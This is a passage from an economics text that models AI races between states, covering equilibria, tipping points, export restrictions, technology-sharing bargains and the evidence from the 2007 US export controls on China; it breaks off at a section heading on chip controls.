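When efforts are complements, every equilibrium lies between two limits, which one can find by iterating best responses from the lowest possible efforts and from the highest (Milgrom and Roberts 1990, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*). In the complements example with no restriction, starting from zero gives 0.710, 0.766 and 0.768. Starting from an infinitely fast rival gives 0.810, 0.769 and 0.768. Both sequences reach 0.768, so there is only one equilibrium. States that learn by trial and error would end up there too, because the limits also hold for a wide range of learning rules.

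When two states' efforts are substitutes, the same check works after one extra step. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, explain that reversing the scale for one player, so that "more" means less effort for state 2, turns the game into one with complements. In the substitutes example, state 1's effort would never exceed 0.846, its best response when state 2 makes no effort. State 2's effort will therefore be at least 0.647, so state 1's will be at most 0.679, and state 2's at least 0.673. Further rounds bring both bounds to 0.674.

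The slope formula implies that if a is at least half of b + d for both states, the product of the slopes is below one everywhere, so there is exactly one equilibrium and iteration always converges to it. All six rows of the table meet this condition. A model that doesn't meet it may still have only one equilibrium.

In the Tullock contest, which suits bidding for scarce chips, iteration converges even faster. With a prize of 100 and a first guess of 4, the best responses are 16, 24, 24.99 and 25.00. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, proves that identical players converge this quickly for a broad class of costs. Convergence is fast because, at equal efforts, each side's best response barely changes when the other moves a little, so each step roughly squares the error.

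### Two equilibria between defensive states

The rule fails when states want the capability mainly for protection. Richardson's equations suggest what may happen then. If both countries are content (g is negative) but each reacts strongly to the other's arms, arms grow without limit above a certain level and shrink to nothing below it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* points out that two countries with no aggressive intent can therefore have an arms race.

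In the a, b, d model, rising costs eventually stop the growth, so a second stable equilibrium takes the place of the runaway. Suppose that the capability is worth nothing to its holder except as protection. Then a and b are 0, and let d be 2. Remove the background rate, so that neither state can acquire the capability by accident. Finally, let effort cost c0e + e²/2, so that even the first small effort has a real price, at a rate of c0 per unit. A state that makes any effort does best when:

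c0 + e1 = 2/(ρ + e1)² − 2/(ρ + e1 + e2)²

If the rival makes no effort, the right side is zero and so is the best effort. Two such states can therefore both make no effort indefinitely. But with c0 at 1, there is also an equilibrium in which each makes an effort of about 0.54 only because the other does. Each is then worse off by 1.54 in present value than if neither made any effort. Effort accounts for 0.69 of this loss, and the risk of being left behind accounts for the other 0.85.

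A tipping point lies between the two equilibria, at about 0.013. If both states start at 0.012, their best responses fall to 0.007 and then to zero. If they start at 0.014, their best responses rise to 0.023, 0.078, 0.243, 0.421 and 0.506 on the way to 0.54. Each state's response slope is about 8 at the tipping point, so the product of the two slopes is far above one. At the high equilibrium, each slope is about 0.26.

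Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, reach a similar result for a different reason. In their model, weapons that depend on software and electronics become cheaper per unit as production grows, which can create several stable equilibria. Both sides are better off at an equilibrium with fewer weapons, and an arms control agreement could move them to it. In the example here, effort becomes more expensive as it grows, and the second equilibrium comes entirely from fear of the rival.

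### Why a restriction can have a sudden effect

Suppose a supplier of chips or models restricts both states' access, raising c0 for each. Zero effort remains an equilibrium throughout, and the other two solutions change as follows.

| Starting cost, c0 | Tipping point | High-effort equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 3.1 | 0.087 | 0.154 |
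| 3.2 | None | None |

Effort in the race falls fairly steadily until c0 reaches about 3.19. By then the tipping point has risen to meet the high equilibrium, at an effort of about 0.12, and both disappear. A slightly tighter restriction takes both states from 0.12 to zero, because each state had a reason to continue only while the other did, and the higher cost removes that reason for both.

Someone who studied only the restriction's earlier stages would not have predicted this. Raising c0 from 3 to 3.1 lowers effort by 0.02, and at that rate the race would continue until c0 was well above 3.5.

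If the supplier later lifts the restriction and c0 returns to 1, zero effort is still an equilibrium, and the race restarts only if something pushes effort past the tipping point. A temporary restriction could therefore end a race permanently if it was tight enough. A restriction that raised c0 only to 3 would have no lasting effect, because effort would rise back to 0.54 once it was lifted.

Restricting one state can also end the race for both. If c0 rises to 3 for state 2 and stays at 1 for state 1, their efforts fall to 0.28 and 0.44, respectively. If state 2's c0 rises above about 6.55, both states stop competing, even though state 1's own costs haven't changed. This is an extreme form of the slowing in the complements row of the earlier table. It assumes that state 1 wants the capability only for protection, which few governments would say of frontier AI. If state 1 gained even modestly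 from being the sole holder, it might continue alone, and state 2 would again have a reason to fear it.

### Why mutual restraint is fragile

With c0 at 1, the tipping point is about 2 per cent of the effort in the race. A state working at that level would expect to wait nearly 80 years for the capability. If each government suspected the other of having a programme even slightly larger than this, both would start to build.

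Leaks can have the same effect even when no state is making an effort. If each state had an independent chance of more than about 1.25 per cent a year of acquiring the capability by luck, zero effort would no longer be an equilibrium. Independence matters because an open release that reached both states on the same day would leave neither behind and give neither a reason to race.

Doubt about the rival's type can also eliminate the equilibrium in which neither state makes an effort. Suppose each state thinks its rival may be an aggressive type that will make an effort of 0.54 whatever happens. If the probability of this is above about 7 per cent, an ordinary state will make some effort even if it expects other ordinary states to make none. Its rival reasons in the same way, so each state must also respond to the effort it expects from an ordinary rival, and the only remaining equilibrium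 is the race.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that the probability can be far smaller. In its model, states differ in how readily they arm. The few aggressive states are certain to arm. Those that are nearly as aggressive then arm out of fear of them, the next group arms out of fear of both, and so on through the whole range. If states are varied enough, an arms race is certain even when almost no state wants one.

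They also find that talks can help, even though states can promise anything freely and nobody can enforce the promises. The messages carry some information because not every state chooses to sound peaceful, although each seems to have a reason to, since it would like its rival to stay unarmed. A fairly tough state wants above all to do whatever its rival does, so it prefers to speak aggressively and learn what the rival will do. When aggressive states are rare enough, an equilibrium with talks reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero. Talks do not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

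History gives examples of both outcomes. Baliga and Sjöström describe how Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913 and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that he did not intend to keep. Both sides may have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

Roussel and colleagues use "Trust" to describe a world in which two states could either race or pause together. In their model, Trust becomes more likely as the winner's advantage shrinks, because each state would then lose less if the other broke the pause. In the example here, a smaller left-behind loss, d, would help in the same way. If d fell from 2 to 1 with c0 at 1, the tipping point would rise from 0.013 to about 0.03.

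### Common mistakes in solving the model

**Reading effort as success is a mistake.** In the complements case after the restriction, state 2 makes more effort than state 1 but has a rate 38 per cent lower. Smith makes the same point about military budgets, which measure a country's inputs rather than the capability they produce. Modellers make this mistake when they report spending alone or put one state's spending into the other's best response.

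Whether efforts are complements can also depend on how one measures them. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race over several periods, they are complements if one measures each side's stock of arms in each period, but not if one measures how much each side adds to it. A modeller who extends the AI contest to several years would first have to choose between measuring total computing power and annual purchases.

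A modeller who halves k for state 2 but recalculates only that state's effort wrongly holds state 1's effort fixed. In the substitutes case, this gives 0.599 for state 2, close to the equilibrium value of 0.584, but it leaves state 1 far from its best response. At state 1's old effort of 0.674, the marginal cost of effort is 0.67 and the marginal benefit is 0.84. Substituting the final efforts into both equilibrium conditions reveals the mistake.

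**Assuming one equilibrium is a mistake.** A program that starts from efforts of 0.01 will return zero effort for the defensive states, and one that starts from 0.02 will return a race. Different answers from different starting points are the clearest sign of a second equilibrium. A program that only looks for points where marginal cost equals marginal benefit can miss the equilibrium at zero effort, because marginal cost there is 1 and marginal benefit is 0.

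Such a program may also stop at the tipping point and give misleading results. The tipping point rises from 0.013 to 0.075 as c0 goes from 1 to 3, so the restriction would seem to make both states work almost six times as hard. Vives and Vravosinos warn more generally that, with complements, if a change that should discourage effort appears to raise it and the solution moves smoothly, that solution is unstable and the states would not stay there.

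Some papers rule out multiple equilibria by assumption. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models investment in AI by cyber attackers and defenders, and finds that when the equilibrium is unique, investment settles there from any starting point. The paper excludes defences that AI attacks wear down exponentially, because these can produce several equilibria. This simplifies the analysis, but the stability result then applies only if real defences hold up better than the excluded ones.

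## Letting a government choose how tightly to restrict

In the worked example, both states adjusted to an assumed halving of state 2's productivity. In practice, a government chooses the restriction, and it can try to predict these adjustments before it acts. The restriction is then a move in the game, and the government is a Stackelberg leader, like the café that signed its staff contract first.

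### Reasoning backwards

Suppose state 1 controls something that state 2 needs, such as chips. State 1 first announces how much it will cut state 2's productivity, and both states then choose their efforts. For each possible cut, state 1 works out the equilibrium efforts, calculates its own payoff and subtracts the cost of the restriction. It then announces the cut with the highest net payoff.

The table does this for the case of complements, in which a state gains 1 per year if only it has the capability and 0.5 if both states do, and loses 1 if only its rival does. The gain from delay is how much the present value of state 1's payoff rises when its rival is slower. The two costs are invented.

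| Cut in state 2's productivity | State 2's expected wait (years) | Gain from delay | Lost sales | Enforcement cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Half | 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Three quarters | 2.7 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All | 5.0 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

State 1 does best by cutting access by three quarters. Each further quarter gains it more than the one before, so if enforcement costs rose only in proportion to the cut, it would choose either a complete ban or no restriction. A partial restriction makes sense because the last few routes are the hardest and most expensive to close, even before the number of participants grows, as Sytsma expects.

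The gain from delaying state 2 depends on how much its success would hurt state 1. If a state were just as well off sharing the capability as holding it alone, and lost nothing by being left behind, it would gain nothing from delaying its rival. Each state can benefit from delaying the other even when their efforts do not affect each other, as in the earlier separable case where a is 4, b is 1 and d is 3.

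Lost sales can also slow the leader's own research. If the restriction that cuts three quarters also lowered state 1's productivity by 10 per cent, state 1 would lose a further 0.06, more than half of its net gain. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, by Ma, Wang and Zhu, estimates a trade model from trade flows and patent citations. In its simulation, US export controls on China slow technological progress in both countries, because less knowledge flows into China and American research spending falls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a forecast that chip restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, but also a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Both may be right, because a very profitable company can lose sales without cutting its research, at least for a while.

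### What third states do

Other suppliers can undo part of a restriction, but the leader still bears its full cost. Suppose state 1 pays to cut state 2's productivity by three quarters, but a third state sells state 2 enough to limit the cut to half. State 1 then spends 0.29 to gain 0.20 and would have done better not to restrict at all.

Third states also respond by protecting their own access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool computing power with their neighbours. Guarantees keep them as customers of the leader, while open-weight models and pooled computing power make them less dependent on it.

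An ally may go further and develop its own version of the restricted technology. Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, describe how the United States refused Australia electronic equipment that protects fighter aircraft. Australia then spent many years developing a substitute, with some success. A leader that considers only how long a restriction delays its main target would miss this effect.

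### Why commitment matters

State 1's best choice in the table, a cut of three quarters, works only if state 2 believes it. State 2 chooses an effort of 0.68 if it expects that cut and 0.78 if it expects a cut of half. The harsher cut is attractive partly because it discourages effort, but once state 2 has chosen its effort, relaxing the cut no longer raises it. State 1 would then do better to relax the cut to a half, since it would give up 0.16 of its gain from delay and save 0.18 in costs.

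State 2 can foresee this, so it expects a cut of half from the beginning and chooses the higher effort. State 1 then has no reason to choose a different cut. State 1's net gain is 0.09 instead of 0.10. The loss is small here because state 2's effort does not change much, but it could be far larger if state 2 were deciding whether to begin a programme at all.

A leader may also need to commit to leaving access open. If customers invest in substitutes because they expect a ban, the leader loses sales even if it never imposes one. The June 2026 order and its quick reversal made both commitments harder to believe.

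### When the target already has a substitute

The case for restriction weakens quickly as substitutes improve. If open releases gave state 2 a background rate of 2 per year, even cutting state 2's productivity to zero would gain state 1 only 0.02. The mildest restriction in the table costs 0.04, so state 1 should not restrict access.

Once state 2 has the capability, a restriction can no longer delay its acquisition. Restricting chips might still limit how many copies of a model state 2 can run, but that reduces the benefit state 2 gets from the capability, not the rate at which it acquires the capability. The leader would also have to consider whether the restriction slows state 2's work on the next capability. A government that justifies a chip control by the delay it causes should therefore review the control when an adequate substitute appears.

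### When a leader shares its technology

Economists have studied related choices for technology in general. In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model when a leading country would share its technology with a laggard. The technology is dual-use, meaning it improves a country's production of weapons and consumer goods equally. First, the leader decides whether to offer it and the laggard whether to accept. Then each country divides its resources between weapons and goods. With some probability there is peace, and each country consumes what it has made. Otherwise they fight over everything both have produced, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons.

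When the laggard gets better technology, it produces more goods, which the leader might capture, but it also arms more heavily. A very poor laggard puts everything it has into weapons, so any small improvement goes into weapons too and the leader loses. A richer laggard also makes goods, and the leader gains from the improvement. If conflict is certain, the leader goes from losing to gaining when the laggard is one third as productive as the leader.

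A transfer can take a laggard past this line in a single step, so the leader compares its payoffs before and after the transfer. If conflict is certain and the laggard can absorb the technology fully, the formulas imply that the leader refuses to share when the laggard's productivity is below 12.5 per cent of the leader's, and shares otherwise. The cut-off rises to about 26 per cent if the laggard can reach only half of the leader's level, and the leader never shares if the laggard can reach no more than a third. With full absorption and an even chance of peace, the cut-off falls to about 5 per cent.

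Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because leaders refuse to help the countries furthest behind. They find some support for it in patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. Using sanctions as a sign of conflict, they find that fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards when the technological gap was wider and when the laggard was less able to absorb technology.

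This is hard to reconcile with the US chip controls on China, which is a close rival rather than a distant laggard. The most likely explanation is that the controls target military uses. Camacho and colleagues find that if a technology improves only weapons production, the leader always loses when the laggard's technology improves, however small the gap. If it improves only the production of consumer goods, the leader is always willing to share it, but the laggard may refuse because better civilian technology would lead it to arm less and the leader to arm more. The case for restricting an AI capability therefore depends on its uses as well as on the gap between the states.

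The laggard in this model also cannot develop the technology itself, so a refusal has no later downside for the leader. In a contest over AI, however, a refusal might lead the laggard to increase its effort.

### Influencing a rival's research through trade

Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, let the rival's research respond. In their model, foreign workers choose research or production, whichever pays better. The home government has no military motive, but it may want less foreign research because it is still building its own technology. It can tax exports and subsidise domestic research.

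An export tax raises prices abroad. If foreign buyers expect prices to be relatively lower later, they gain by waiting, which raises the real interest rate and makes research with distant rewards less attractive. Higher prices also reduce real wages, which makes research cheaper and encourages it. The interest rate effect is stronger when people are reluctant enough to shift consumption between years. If they are less reluctant, the wage effect is stronger and the government would choose a lower tax than it otherwise would.

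A government that can commit needs only export taxes, because it can set their whole path in advance. Without commitment, it would always want a higher tax next year than it had promised, so nobody believes the promise. The government can influence today's prices but not expectations about later ones, so it subsidises its own research instead, because better technology at home will change future prices and wages abroad. Bai and colleagues find that it does this even though the subsidy distorts an otherwise efficient economy.

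A state that cannot convince others that a restriction will last might therefore turn to subsidies. In the a, b, d model, subsidies would discourage a rival only if the rival treats the two efforts as substitutes.

The obvious weakness of this analysis is that it assumes the foreign government does nothing. Bai and colleagues reply that retaliation would make the home government's tariffs milder without removing its reason for them, and that both countries would end up worse off. In their simplest case, which has one industry, the incentive to impose tariffs also disappears in the long run. With many industries it persists, because each country wants to steer foreign research away from its own strongest industries. If the United States and China both export chips to the rest of the world, each raises tariffs on the other's chips, and also on textiles from elsewhere to draw the other's research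 into textiles.

### Taxing exports with military uses

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, add a military contest to a trade model. Each country's security depends on the ratio of its military equipment to its rival's, and both buy some of that equipment from each other. In the version without supply chains, the best export tax, as a share of the price the buyer pays, is:

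(1 + mS)/η

Here S is the share of exports that goes to the foreign military, m is the ratio of home to foreign military spending, and η measures how sharply foreign buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. When S is zero, the formula gives the ordinary tax of a country that uses its market power. If 20 per cent of chip exports go to the foreign military, as in Alekseev and Lin's illustration, and m is 2.5 and η is 4, the military use raises the tax from 25 to 37.5 per cent of the price. If buyers could switch more easily and η were 8, the tax would be about 19 per cent.

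Supply chains lower the ideal tax because some of the chips come back inside electronics that the exporting country's own consumers buy. But governments rarely fine-tune taxes for security reasons. If they can choose only between free sale and a ban, a ban is better when the ideal tax would be high enough.

The case for export taxes also depends on whether governments set trade policy before military budgets. Setting trade policy first strengthens the case if more expensive inputs would lead the rival to spend less on its military, and weakens it if the rival would spend more to make up for the higher prices.

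Alekseev and Lin fit a larger version of their model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. In this version, American export policy is much more powerful if the whole Western coalition takes part. Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. Subsidies to a country's own defence industry have about five times as much effect as trade policy, because most military production is domestic. The model matches actual military spending only if winning the conflict is worth 2.5 times annual US output, although this figure is sensitive to assumptions about existing stockpiles.

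In this model, the target can buy elsewhere but cannot learn to make a better chip. The model partly accounts for this through the price sensitivity of the target's purchases, since a country that can replace American chips with its own should face a lower tax. But that sensitivity probably grows as new suppliers appear, so a tax that suits the first year of a restriction may be too high for the tenth.

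### Two powers that restrict each other

China also controls things that the United States needs, so a model with a single restricting government leaves out China's ability to restrict supplies. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons, which are large countries that can threaten others with a loss of supplies. They sell inputs to each other and finished technology to the rest of the world. An example would be American chips that Chinese companies use to build AI products, which then compete with American products abroad.

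Both hegemons first decide how heavily to tax the inputs they sell each other. They then demand payments, political concessions or reduced purchases from the other hegemon, among other things, and threaten to cut off any third country that refuses. Finally, production and trade take place. A third country can resist more easily if the other hegemon offers a good alternative, so each hegemon has a reason to make its rival's products worse or more expensive.

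Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemons try to contain each other when third countries see their products as close substitutes. Each gives up profitable sales to its rival because the power it gains over third countries is worth more to it than the lost profit. When the products serve separate purposes, weakening the rival brings little extra power, so the hegemons accommodate each other and concentrate on profit. Each may even encourage third countries to buy from its rival, because the rival needs its inputs to produce more.

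This differs from Alekseev and Lin, for whom better substitutes weaken the case for restriction, because the substitutes are different. A leader has less reason to restrict chips if the target can get similar chips elsewhere, but more reason if the target's AI products compete closely with its own. Both conditions may now hold for the United States as Chinese chips and models improve.

Third countries can benefit from the rivalry because each hegemon has to offer them better terms than it would without a rival, and because the hegemons' demands to avoid each other's products partly cancel out. Third countries can lose when the hegemons accommodate each other. But if a hegemon is already containing its rival, tightening restrictions further usually harms third countries by weakening their alternative supplier.

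The threats are credible because Clayton and colleagues assume each third country is too small for its loss to hurt the hegemon. That is reasonable for many countries but not for the European Union or Japan, which are important customers of American companies and supply some of their inputs. Clayton and colleagues also hold the supply of inputs fixed, so no country can escape dependence by doing its own research.

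In their model, whether one hegemon's restriction leads the other to tighten or relax its own depends on how demand in third countries responds to prices. Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Who Starts the Trade War?*, use a simpler model and find that, under certain conditions, there is only one Nash equilibrium, in which both sides intervene. The advanced country controls its high-technology exports, and the other makes foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market.

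The running example gives a similar result. Suppose each state can halve the other's productivity at the total cost in the table, 0.11. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 0.59. If only one does, it gets 0.68 and the other gets 0.18. If both do, each gets 0.29, and each state's expected wait rises from about 12 months to 21. The two states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

The choice changes when each state can retaliate against the other's restriction. A state that expects certain retaliation gets 0.59 if both leave access open and 0.29 if both restrict it, so it does better to leave access open as long as its rival does the same. Export restrictions are mostly public, so the other side can respond quickly. It may take longer to notice companies handing over technology under private contracts, so a bargain to stop both practices would be harder to keep.

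### Offering access in return for restraint

A leader could also try to slow a rival by sharing AI models or know-how with it, but unconditional sharing can reduce only the rival's effort, not its progress. In the one-state model, sharing reverses the effects of restriction. A published AI model raises the background rate and lowers effort, while know-how raises productivity and can raise or lower effort. In both cases, the state acquires the capability sooner.

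*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) studies a leading state sharing AI knowledge with a laggard on the condition that the laggard stops its own research. In the model, two states gradually accumulate discoveries, each useful in itself. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce a transformative system that benefits its owner and harms the other state. Research can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the proposed bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

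The laggard gains knowledge without doing the research itself, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. The leader has also tested everything it hands over, so there are fewer accidents. But the bargain may hold only when the gap is a certain size, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing.

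Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. If the yearly loss from coming second falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader has less to fear from a race and will not share, whatever the distance. Such a bargain is impossible if each ordinary discovery is valuable enough relative to the expected harm from accidents.

A restriction that widens the gap might therefore rule out a bargain that was possible before. It could also make one possible by holding back a laggard that was too close to the leader to give up. If individual discoveries are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind may drop out without a bargain.

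Paying the laggard to stop often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays, the gap keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to. The laggard foresees this and returns to the race while it still has a chance, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Shared knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return. Access to a hosted model is probably more like money in this respect, since the user learns little about how to build a model and the owner can withdraw access.

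Stafford and Trager take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their main case. States without nuclear weapons would not accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unless they got something in return. The 1968 treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. Critics object that such help can bring a state closer to a bomb, and several studies have found that states that received civilian assistance were more likely to pursue one. But one of those studies also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

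The laggard may prefer to keep the bargain rather than cheat when the transformative system is far off or accidents would be very harmful, even if the leader cannot see its research at all. For AI, though, the parties would have to agree on which research the laggard must give up, and work that improves a model for ordinary use may also bring it closer to the dangerous capability.

### Why those behind publish first

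Open release gives everyone access without conditions. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies a winner-takes-all race between companies or countries, so each cares about its distance from its best competitor. Publishing a model brings help from outside developers but also helps competitors. With the others' choices fixed, a developer publishes if the outside help is worth more than the progress its best competitor makes as a result.

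Suppose three developers have progress scores of 10, 9 and 5. If the last developer publishes its work, it gains 1 from outside help and each competitor gains 0.3, so its gap to the leader shrinks from 5 to 4.3. If the leader publishes, it also gains 1, but the second developer might gain 1.5 from the leader's more advanced methods, which would halve the leader's advantage. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers further behind have more reason to publish first.

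A chip control that pushes a rival's companies further behind may give them more reason to publish, and each release raises the background rate of every other state. If so, the leader's control would speed up many other states even as it delayed the rival.

The model leaves out how much research each developer does, and it assumes that the gains from different releases add up. Two releases that teach the same lesson would be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Mladenovic and colleagues defend the simplicity as a first step, and argue that policies to encourage openness work better if they take account of each developer's position. The next step in applying the model to states would be to let them change their effort after a rival publishes. A laggard that builds on others' releases may stay in a race it would leave if it had to do all the work itself.

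### Opening access later for some than for others

A government or company can also choose when each group gets access. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), an AI laboratory decides how to release a model that can both find and fix software flaws. The laboratory commits to a release schedule, and a defender and an attacker then compete over a set of flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write and test a repair, distribute it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the defender's repair.

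If the attacker and defender get the model at the same time, both work faster, but the attacker still has the shorter task. The attacker has the same advantage if the model is withheld from both, because they then use the previous generation. The defender does better if it gets the model first. Landolt and colleagues find that an early release to defenders is also best for the laboratory, which weighs the defender's gain against the cost of delaying its public launch. They cite Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model.

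The estimates of what each generation of models can do come from a panel of language models, which is a weak basis for exact numbers. But the preference for early release held across the whole range of the panel's estimates. The model also lets the defender see everything the attacker does. Landolt and colleagues point out that this already favours the defender, so the benefit of early access adds to an existing advantage.

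A more serious difficulty for states is that the laboratory decides what both sides can use. A state with its own models, or with a good open-weight substitute, would not have to wait for the release. States are also both attackers and defenders, so an early release to one country's defenders gives its intelligence services the same tools.

Even so, the model gives some support for using restriction to delay a rival's capability rather than to prevent it permanently. A delay of a few months can be worthwhile if defenders repair their most important systems in that time, because the rival's capability then does less harm when it arrives. Earlier repairs also reduce the left-behind loss, d, for any state whose systems they protect. If the leader also offered its rival's hospitals and power companies defensive access, it could lower the rival's effort in the same way as a credible promise not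 to exploit its lead would.

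## Estimating the responses from evidence

The worked examples used invented numbers for how states respond. To replace them with estimates, a researcher would need to know how much effort each state makes, how quickly it acquires each capability, and how both change when access tightens or a rival speeds up. Commey suggests that empirical work should estimate acquisition rates directly and leave effort implicit. That may be enough to compare release policies under fixed conditions, but a government considering a new restriction also needs to know how the restriction would change those rates.

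### Why the two responses are hard to separate

A state that loses access responds both to the restriction and to what the restricting state does next. In the earlier example with substitutes, halving state 2's productivity lowered its effort by 0.090. About 0.075 of this was a response to the restriction, and the other 0.015 was a response to state 1 speeding up. Someone watching state 2's budget would see only the total.

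State 1's response to its rival is easier to identify, provided the restriction affects state 1 only through its rival's pace. In the same example, state 2's rate falls by 0.382 and state 1's effort rises by 0.083, a response of about −0.22 per unit. In the example with complements, the response is about 0.05 per unit, and state 1's effort falls by only 2.5 per cent, which is less than government budgets often change in an ordinary year.

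Governments also tend to change several policies at once. In August 2022 the United States passed large subsidies for domestic chipmaking, and in October it imposed its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China. A later rise in American effort could be a response to slower Chinese progress or a result of the subsidies.

Measuring state 2's response to its rival requires an event that changes state 1's pace but not state 2's access, such as a power shortage at American data centres. In AI, even such an event would not isolate the response, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, and their own progress might slow without any change in effort.

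Restrictions can also be a reaction to the progress they are meant to slow. If a government tightens its controls whenever a rival gets close, tight controls will coincide with fast progress even if they work.

A more basic difficulty in measuring the acquisition rate is that a state acquires each capability only once. Suppose a restriction cuts a state's rate from 0.871 to 0.526, as halving productivity did in the one-state example. Even if the rate is constant within each period, individual waits vary so much that a researcher would need about 32 independent waits before the restriction and 32 after it for the estimated change to be twice its standard error. Nobody has that many for frontier AI. A new model often brings dozens of capabilities, but because they arrive together, they count as little more than one observation.

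### What the 2007 controls did to Chinese firms

The best causal evidence predates the AI race. In June 2007 the US government restricted exports to China of certain dual-use goods. A 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but after a review officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues follow Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013 and compare firms that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with firms that had imported a dropped product but no controlled one. If the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, any difference in how they changed is the effect of the rule.

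| Outcome | Change at affected firms, relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications on other technologies | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
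| Sales | −3.4% |

Affected firms found other foreign suppliers for only part of what they had lost. Their research went well beyond replacing the missing goods, and this response grew over the following years. Firms that had never done research before 2007 responded about as strongly as the others, but firms that already held patents increased their patenting more. Private firms account for most of the increase, although the sample contains too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

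Liu and colleagues also look at Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold them to affected firms. These suppliers increased their patent applications on controlled technologies by 361 per cent, but from a very low starting point. The increase amounts to 0.07 extra applications per supplier per year, or about one a year for every 14 suppliers. The tax records that link suppliers to customers begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same links existed in earlier years.

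The evidence is stronger for the increase in patents than for the increase in research spending. Officials restricted the products that mattered most to the military and were hardest to buy elsewhere, so firms that imported them may have differed from the comparison firms from the start. To address this, Liu and colleagues match each affected firm to a similar comparison firm. The patent increases remain clear in the matched sample, but the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant. Weighting the comparison firms to resemble the affected ones gives estimates that are similar in size but less precise. Copying does not seem to explain the increase in patents, because granted patents also rose, and since 2008 Chinese law has not allowed patents on inventions already known abroad.

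Even with better matching, the study could not measure China's total national response, because it compares two groups of Chinese firms and anything that raised research at both cancels out. If Beijing had responded to the rule with a national research programme open to every manufacturer, the estimate would not include its effect. The estimate would also overstate national effort if affected firms had hired their extra inventors away from the comparison firms.

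The study also measures effort and invention, not when China could make the goods it had lost access to. Imports of the controlled goods stayed low, which could mean that Chinese suppliers had replaced them or that firms were doing without. A frontier AI capability might arrive earlier or later after a similar rise in research. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting technological improvement.

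### More research, but less to learn from

Ma and colleagues try to measure what a country loses when it trades less with a technological leader. They use patent citations as a sign that knowledge has crossed a border, and estimate how citations respond to trade. Because something else could raise both trade and knowledge flows, they look for changes in trade that had nothing to do with technology policy. One source of such changes is better aircraft, which lowered transport costs most for countries far apart by sea and for goods that are light and valuable. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in trade reduces knowledge flows by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. If trade halves, knowledge flows therefore fall by 19 to 29 per cent.

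In the simulation by Ma and colleagues mentioned earlier, US export controls slow technical progress in both China and the United States. China does more research in the affected industries, which agrees with Liu and colleagues, but not enough to make up for the lost knowledge. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the controls lower real income by 0.39 per cent in China and 0.06 per cent in the United States. Ma and colleagues still find the slowdown in both countries in their 2026 version.

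China's experience as trade barriers fell supports the idea that research effort and technical progress can move in opposite directions. Between 1996 and 2007, Chinese industries that faced more competition from imports increased their research more slowly but improved their technology faster. Ma and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern only if it includes both the incentive to do research and the knowledge that arrives with trade.

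The model may overstate how much knowledge an AI restriction would block, because it ties the flow of knowledge to trade in goods. A Chinese laboratory can read American papers, download open weights and query hosted models even if it cannot import chips. But a laboratory without enough chips may be unable to test what it reads, and patent citations would not show this.

### Chip controls and the ways around them

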